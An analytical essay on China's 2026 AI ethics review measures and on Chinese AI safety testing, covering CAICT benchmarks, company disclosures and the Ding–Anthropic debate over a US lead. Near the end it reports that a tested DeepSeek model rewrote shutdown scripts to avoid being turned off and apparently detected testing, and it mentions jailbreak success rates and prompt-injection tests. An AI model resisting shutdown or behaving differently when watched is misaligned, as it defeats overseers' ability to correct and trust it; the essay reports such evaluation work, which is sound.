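On 2 April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other bodies issued trial measures on the ethics review of AI. The measures build on general rules from 2023 for reviewing science and technology. Universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies that work on AI must set up an ethics review committee that includes experts in AI technology, AI applications, ethics and law. The draft had required a committee only "where conditions permit", but the final version removed those words. An organisation without a suitable committee can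 use an outside service centre.

Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) translates the rules in full. To start a review, a project's leader applies to the committee with a plan, an account of the algorithms and data sources, and an assessment of the ethical risks. At least five members must attend an ordinary review. They consider whether the project benefits people and treats them fairly, whether users can control the system, and whether its workings are explained. They also look at record-keeping and how private data is protected.

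The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. It must check on approved projects at least once a year in most cases, and it can suspend or end them. Two members can carry out a simplified review of low-risk projects.

Some projects need a further review by a panel of experts, which local authorities or ministries organise. The requirement covers three kinds of system:

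- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications able to influence public opinion or mobilise society
- highly autonomous decision-making systems used where safety or health is at risk

The item on public opinion uses nearly the same language that Ding identified in 2023 as a sign of political control. CSET's translation of the draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, likewise describes one purpose of the review as confirming that a technology doesn't undermine the party-led social order. One committee may therefore end up doing both ethics review and content control, though the two are different in principle.

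Some systems may also be exempt from review by the outside expert panel. The exemption could apply to recommendation algorithms, generative AI services and "deep synthesis" services (which produce artificial images, sound or text) if they already go through official registration or approval and that process covers ethics. Many of the best-known chatbots could qualify, though their developers would still need the committee's approval.

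The measures have no penalties of their own. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026) points out that authorities must punish violations under other laws, such as those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. If a company skips the review but leaks no data and breaks no other specific duty, it is unclear what penalty it would face.

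The companion AI measures are firmer on this point. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts the highest fine at about $30,000, which applies only when a violation harms someone's life or health. That sum would hardly affect Tencent or ByteDance, but an order to stop offering the service would, and the authorities can issue one.

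### Do the 2026 measures overtake "aspirational"?

Ding was talking about published principles, some six years before these measures, so applying his word to the measures goes beyond what he claimed. It is still a useful test, because he also said the principles would not become law.

Ding is now partly out of date on that narrower point. The 2026 measures require organisations to follow principles such as fairness, transparency and privacy. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, write in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that abstract principles have become procedural requirements that officials can check and enforce. But these are trial measures from ministries, not a statute. The state news agency Xinhua's English report, *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), calls them a "trial guideline".

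The lawyers' description fits the procedure. Organisations must register their committees on a national platform and file annual reports, so an official can find out whether a committee exists and what it has done. The substance is harder to check. The measures apply to projects that "may pose ethical risks", and the people running a project initially decide whether to seek a review. A committee can then meet the wording of the measures by finding the benefits and risks of its employer's product "reasonably balanced", even if an outsider would disagree.

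The measures also don't create the kind of board Ding was looking for in 2020. A company must let its committee work independently, but it also provides the committee's staff, offices and money. The expert panels are more independent of companies, though not of the government.

Early reports describe officials building the review system rather than using it against anyone. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that the industry ministry began a pilot in May in provinces and cities that host national zones for AI innovation. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026) adds that the plan includes more than five standards and a database of risk cases. CAICT was still preparing its own review centre in August, according to MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026). A committee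 that blocked a profitable product, or a company that lost something by skipping the review, would be much better evidence that the system matters in practice.

CAICT plans to help write the supporting standards, review projects and advise companies. The measures bar a service centre from carrying out both the initial and the expert review of the same project, but not from reviewing projects against standards it helped to write.

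In the interview Ding recommended, Zhang Linghan said that China's regulation of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, relies mainly on developers reporting to the government in time and on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers". According to Zhang, it does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

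## Whether Chinese safety testing is carried through

Chinese rules do not require regular red-teaming of frontier models, so much of the testing for dangerous behaviour is voluntary. A published test is therefore better evidence that ethical concerns affect practice than a statement of values is, because testing takes staff and computing time and the results may embarrass the developer. Repeating the test also matters because it lets readers compare a model with its successor, whereas a single round shows only that somebody was interested that year.

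Even a long series of test results can't show why a model improved. The developer may have fixed a fault that a tester found, or may have used better training data for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Ding's check on three benchmarks

In summer 2025 Ding revisited three Chinese safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests for comparing models. His review, ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, opens with an idiom meaning that everything has a beginning but not always an ending.

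| Benchmark | Developer | Launch | Latest update Ding found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperCLUE-Safety | SuperCLUE, a benchmarking group | September 2023 | January 2024 |
| Flames | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University | November 2023 | December 2023 |
| AI Safety Benchmark | CAICT, with the AIIA | April 2024 | May 2025, one of a quarterly series |

Ding called the follow-through "lacking". The most telling case is SuperCLUE, which evidently had the staff and the audience, since it kept posting results for its other benchmarks about once a week, but posted nothing about its safety benchmark. Flames, which measures how well a model keeps to human values in Chinese, is easier to excuse, because academic teams everywhere publish a benchmark and move on.

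CAICT was the clear exception. In the last quarter of 2024, for example, it tested 16 models against attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read.

Ding thought "abandoned" was probably too harsh and said he might have missed things. He noted that SuperCLUE had published a separate security benchmark in December 2024 with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and that it included attempts to get around models' safeguards. He added that developers could also run the old benchmarks themselves, or come to rely on international ones. His review is therefore good evidence that public testing had lapsed, but it could not have detected private testing.

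### The results he had missed

Ding also thought CAICT's tests had narrowed. The first round, in 2024, covered topics such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but the early 2025 results covered only hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up. He repeated the point in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, where he wrote that the only benchmark results he had come across were again about hallucination. All 15 models in that test had hallucination rates above 10 percent.

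In March 2026 he withdrew the claim. He wrote in ChinAI that he had "wrongly determined" that the scope had shrunk, because he had missed CAICT's detailed tests of coding models from July 2025.

Ding's correction was a little hard on himself. His original review treats the May 2025 results as the latest, so he may have written it before the July tests, and according to AI Safety in China, CAICT first published the coding results in full in a report late that year. The correction applies better to the later issue, where he repeated the claim. AI Safety in China also says that CAICT's published results did narrow during 2025, to hallucination and the security of coding models. Ding had overlooked one of those subjects, but he was right that questions about power-seeking had dropped out of the published results.

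The July tests covered nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two of the 15 models high risk, nine medium, three low and one controllable. These are fairly frank findings from an institute under the ministry responsible for promoting the industry.

CAICT did not disclose which model received which rating. At least five of the nine Qwen models must have been rated medium or high risk, because DeepSeek and Zhipu had only six models between them. Readers cannot infer anything about how DeepSeek's or Zhipu's models were rated.

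This anonymity removes most of the public pressure that a bad result could create. A bank choosing a coding model cannot tell which two are high-risk, and a journalist cannot ask their developers what went wrong. Anonymity probably also makes companies more willing to take part. Developers may still face pressure in private, since they presumably learn their own scores and the ministry could ask for them. In China, a ministry's displeasure may matter more to a company than criticism in a newspaper, but outsiders cannot check whether a poor score ever displeases the ministry.

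CAICT sometimes names the model it tested. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, it found that 6 percent of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, and called this a "new type of content security risk". It also reported that a Chinese reasoning model's harmful output rose by 200 percent when testers tried to induce such output, but it did not name the model.

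### CAICT's tests in 2026

CAICT released a much broader version of its benchmark in February 2026. The new version adds tests for deception, loss of control, model self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields, as well as tests for particular industries and for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks for a user). In the first results of the year, agents running on users' own devices seldom produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. AI Safety in China noted that the tests CAICT had announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark, and that it was unclear when CAICT would run the rest.

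In November CAICT published its third-quarter results, on sycophancy, the tendency to go along with users at the expense of accuracy or principle. TMTPost's *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* reports that the 26 models tested, which the announcement does not name, gave in to users 9.4 percent of the time on average, and the worst did so 25.5 percent of the time. Fourteen models were above 10 percent and 11 were below 5 percent, with only one in between. This sharp split suggests that developers can do a good deal to reduce sycophancy if they try.

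CAICT has kept its benchmark going for more than two and a half years, which answers much of Ding's original complaint. Publishing results on deception and loss of control would be a harder test, because CAICT ranks AGI risk as a medium-low priority. It also planned to issue certificates to companies whose models it assessed in June and July. Companies can advertise the certificates, but if CAICT keeps poor results anonymous, buyers will mostly hear about the good ones.

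Other Chinese institutions are only now starting to build safety benchmarks. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July a research centre led by the industry ministry began recruiting companies to build one covering 31 risks. The centre said existing frameworks did not meet the need, although CAICT, under the same ministry, had overhauled its own five months earlier.

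No central body does safety testing for the government. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes mainly represented the country abroad and did not test models itself. Members such as CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory did, but the quality of their tests was sometimes unclear.

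### What companies promised and what they published

The China AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) issued its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* in December 2024, and 17 companies signed them, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* The signatories, which include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, promised to set up safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and carry out safety research. Chinese participation was much broader than in an earlier international set of commitments, where the Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted only one Chinese frontier company among the signatories. Those earlier commitments encouraged companies to define red lines for dangerous capabilities and plan what to do if a model crossed one.

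In July 2025, DeepSeek and other companies described how they had carried out the AIIA commitments, but such self-reports are weak evidence. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites research that found Chinese labs acknowledged tests for dangerous capabilities but had not systematically adopted them. In February 2026, 13 companies signed another set of commitments, this one on agents.

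China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the models, and only nine had results by launch day. Companies may have tested others privately. Many of the models were also released before the AIIA commitments, so the total does not show whether signing them changed anything. But the nine companies include at least four that promised transparency in 2024 (Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and DeepSeek), and a rate this low is hard to reconcile with that promise.

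Companies did more in autumn 2026. Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, lists several measures:

- Tencent published an 81-page system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, for Hy4. It was the first major Chinese AI company to include outside evaluations of frontier risks.
- Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of its latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.
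- Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, carried out security reviews before releasing GLM 5.3's weights, the files that let anyone run the model, in stages.
- Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed.

Of these examples, Moonshot's decision is the best evidence that safety concerns matter in practice, because the company made its product worse at something customers might pay for. Zhipu and Alibaba also accepted limits on distribution, but a company can have commercial reasons to keep its best model closed.

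A reorganisation at ByteDance is harder to interpret. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a new top-level unit whose work covers sourcing, generating and cleaning training data and checking its quality. ByteDance would need to do most of this even if it had no interest in safety.

### Chinese and American models compared

Besides publishing its own account, DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to test its V4 Pro 0813 model. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the two agreed the fee in advance and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. The testers compared the model with its predecessor, GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

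DeepSeek's model had weaker dangerous capabilities than the best proprietary and open-weight models in all five areas tested: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. It was also much safer than its predecessor. But its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their methods to its defences. Guardrails restored 18 to 47 points, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

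In tests without guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 percent of relevant cases to avoid being turned off. Guardrails cut that to 12 percent. Concordia AI advises caution about these results because the model often showed signs of detecting that it was being tested.

Unlike CAICT's anonymous ratings, the assessment names the model and reports embarrassing results, but it cannot show that testing changed the model. Concordia AI published it in late November, so if "0813" refers to a release on 13 August, the findings came too late to affect that version. It will be more informative to see whether DeepSeek's next model resists shutdown less often.

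Concordia AI is also close to some of the companies it assesses. In the same month it published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which its staff wrote with three people from Z.AI, the developer of one of the comparison models. There is no obvious sign of favouritism, since DeepSeek's guarded model did as well as or better than comparable open-weight models.

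American models have generally done better on safeguards. In Concordia AI's wider comparison from 2025, presented in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk scores, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and the Chinese company MiniMax rose sharply before falling. A US government centre found a wider gap. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. That version of R1 is now old, and DeepSeek has improved since.

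American models have stronger safeguards but are also more capable, so they do not necessarily pose less danger overall. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported in *AI Safety in China* that safeguards against misuse were improving across frontier models, but safety against loss of control had stagnated.

### Whether an American lead is safer

In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic used the gap to argue for tighter American controls on China's access to advanced chips, so that the United States has a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. If Chinese labs are close behind, Anthropic argues, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments will hesitate to regulate because they fear losing ground. A large lead, it says, would give democracies time to set the rules and more influence over safety in China. Anthropic accepts that more Chinese researchers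 now worry about AI risks, but says this has not produced practices equal to those of American labs. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety results by 2025.

Ding replied about two weeks later in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He was not convinced that a large American lead would necessarily make AI safer, and thought researchers should examine the assumption more closely. He cited a theoretical paper by Armstrong and colleagues on races to build AI, which finds that when teams keep information private, adding more teams increases risk at low capability but reduces it at higher capability. This supports his view only indirectly, because the finding concerns the number of teams rather than the size of the leader's advantage.

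The two sides mostly agree on the facts about Chinese testing. Ding himself had found a year earlier that follow-through was lacking. They disagree about what a leader would do with its advantage, and Anthropic's figures on Chinese labs do not settle that. An American company with a two-year lead might use the time to work on safety, or it might keep racing its American rivals. Anthropic would also gain commercially from restrictions on Chinese competitors, which is a reason to examine its argument carefully but does not refute it.

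The more serious objection to Ding is about speed. He argues that general-purpose technologies spread slowly, citing the decades electricity took to transform armed forces. One reader commented beneath the essay that Ding does not take seriously the chance of massive improvement on a short timeline, and gives only a sentence to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves. The reader has a point, because slow adoption across an economy offers little protection against a danger that needs only one laboratory or one attacker. Some uses also spread fast. Anthropic says that Firefox's developers, with early access to its Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

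Rapid AI progress would make a lead more valuable, but it would also make China's cooperation more important. Thorbecke reports that Zhipu co-founder Tang Jie has said recursive self-improvement will require countries to work together on safety. Ding thinks tighter chip controls would undermine such cooperation, especially if checks built into chips become a useful way to verify agreements on AI. He accepts that the controls might still be worth it, but asks their supporters to acknowledge this drawback.
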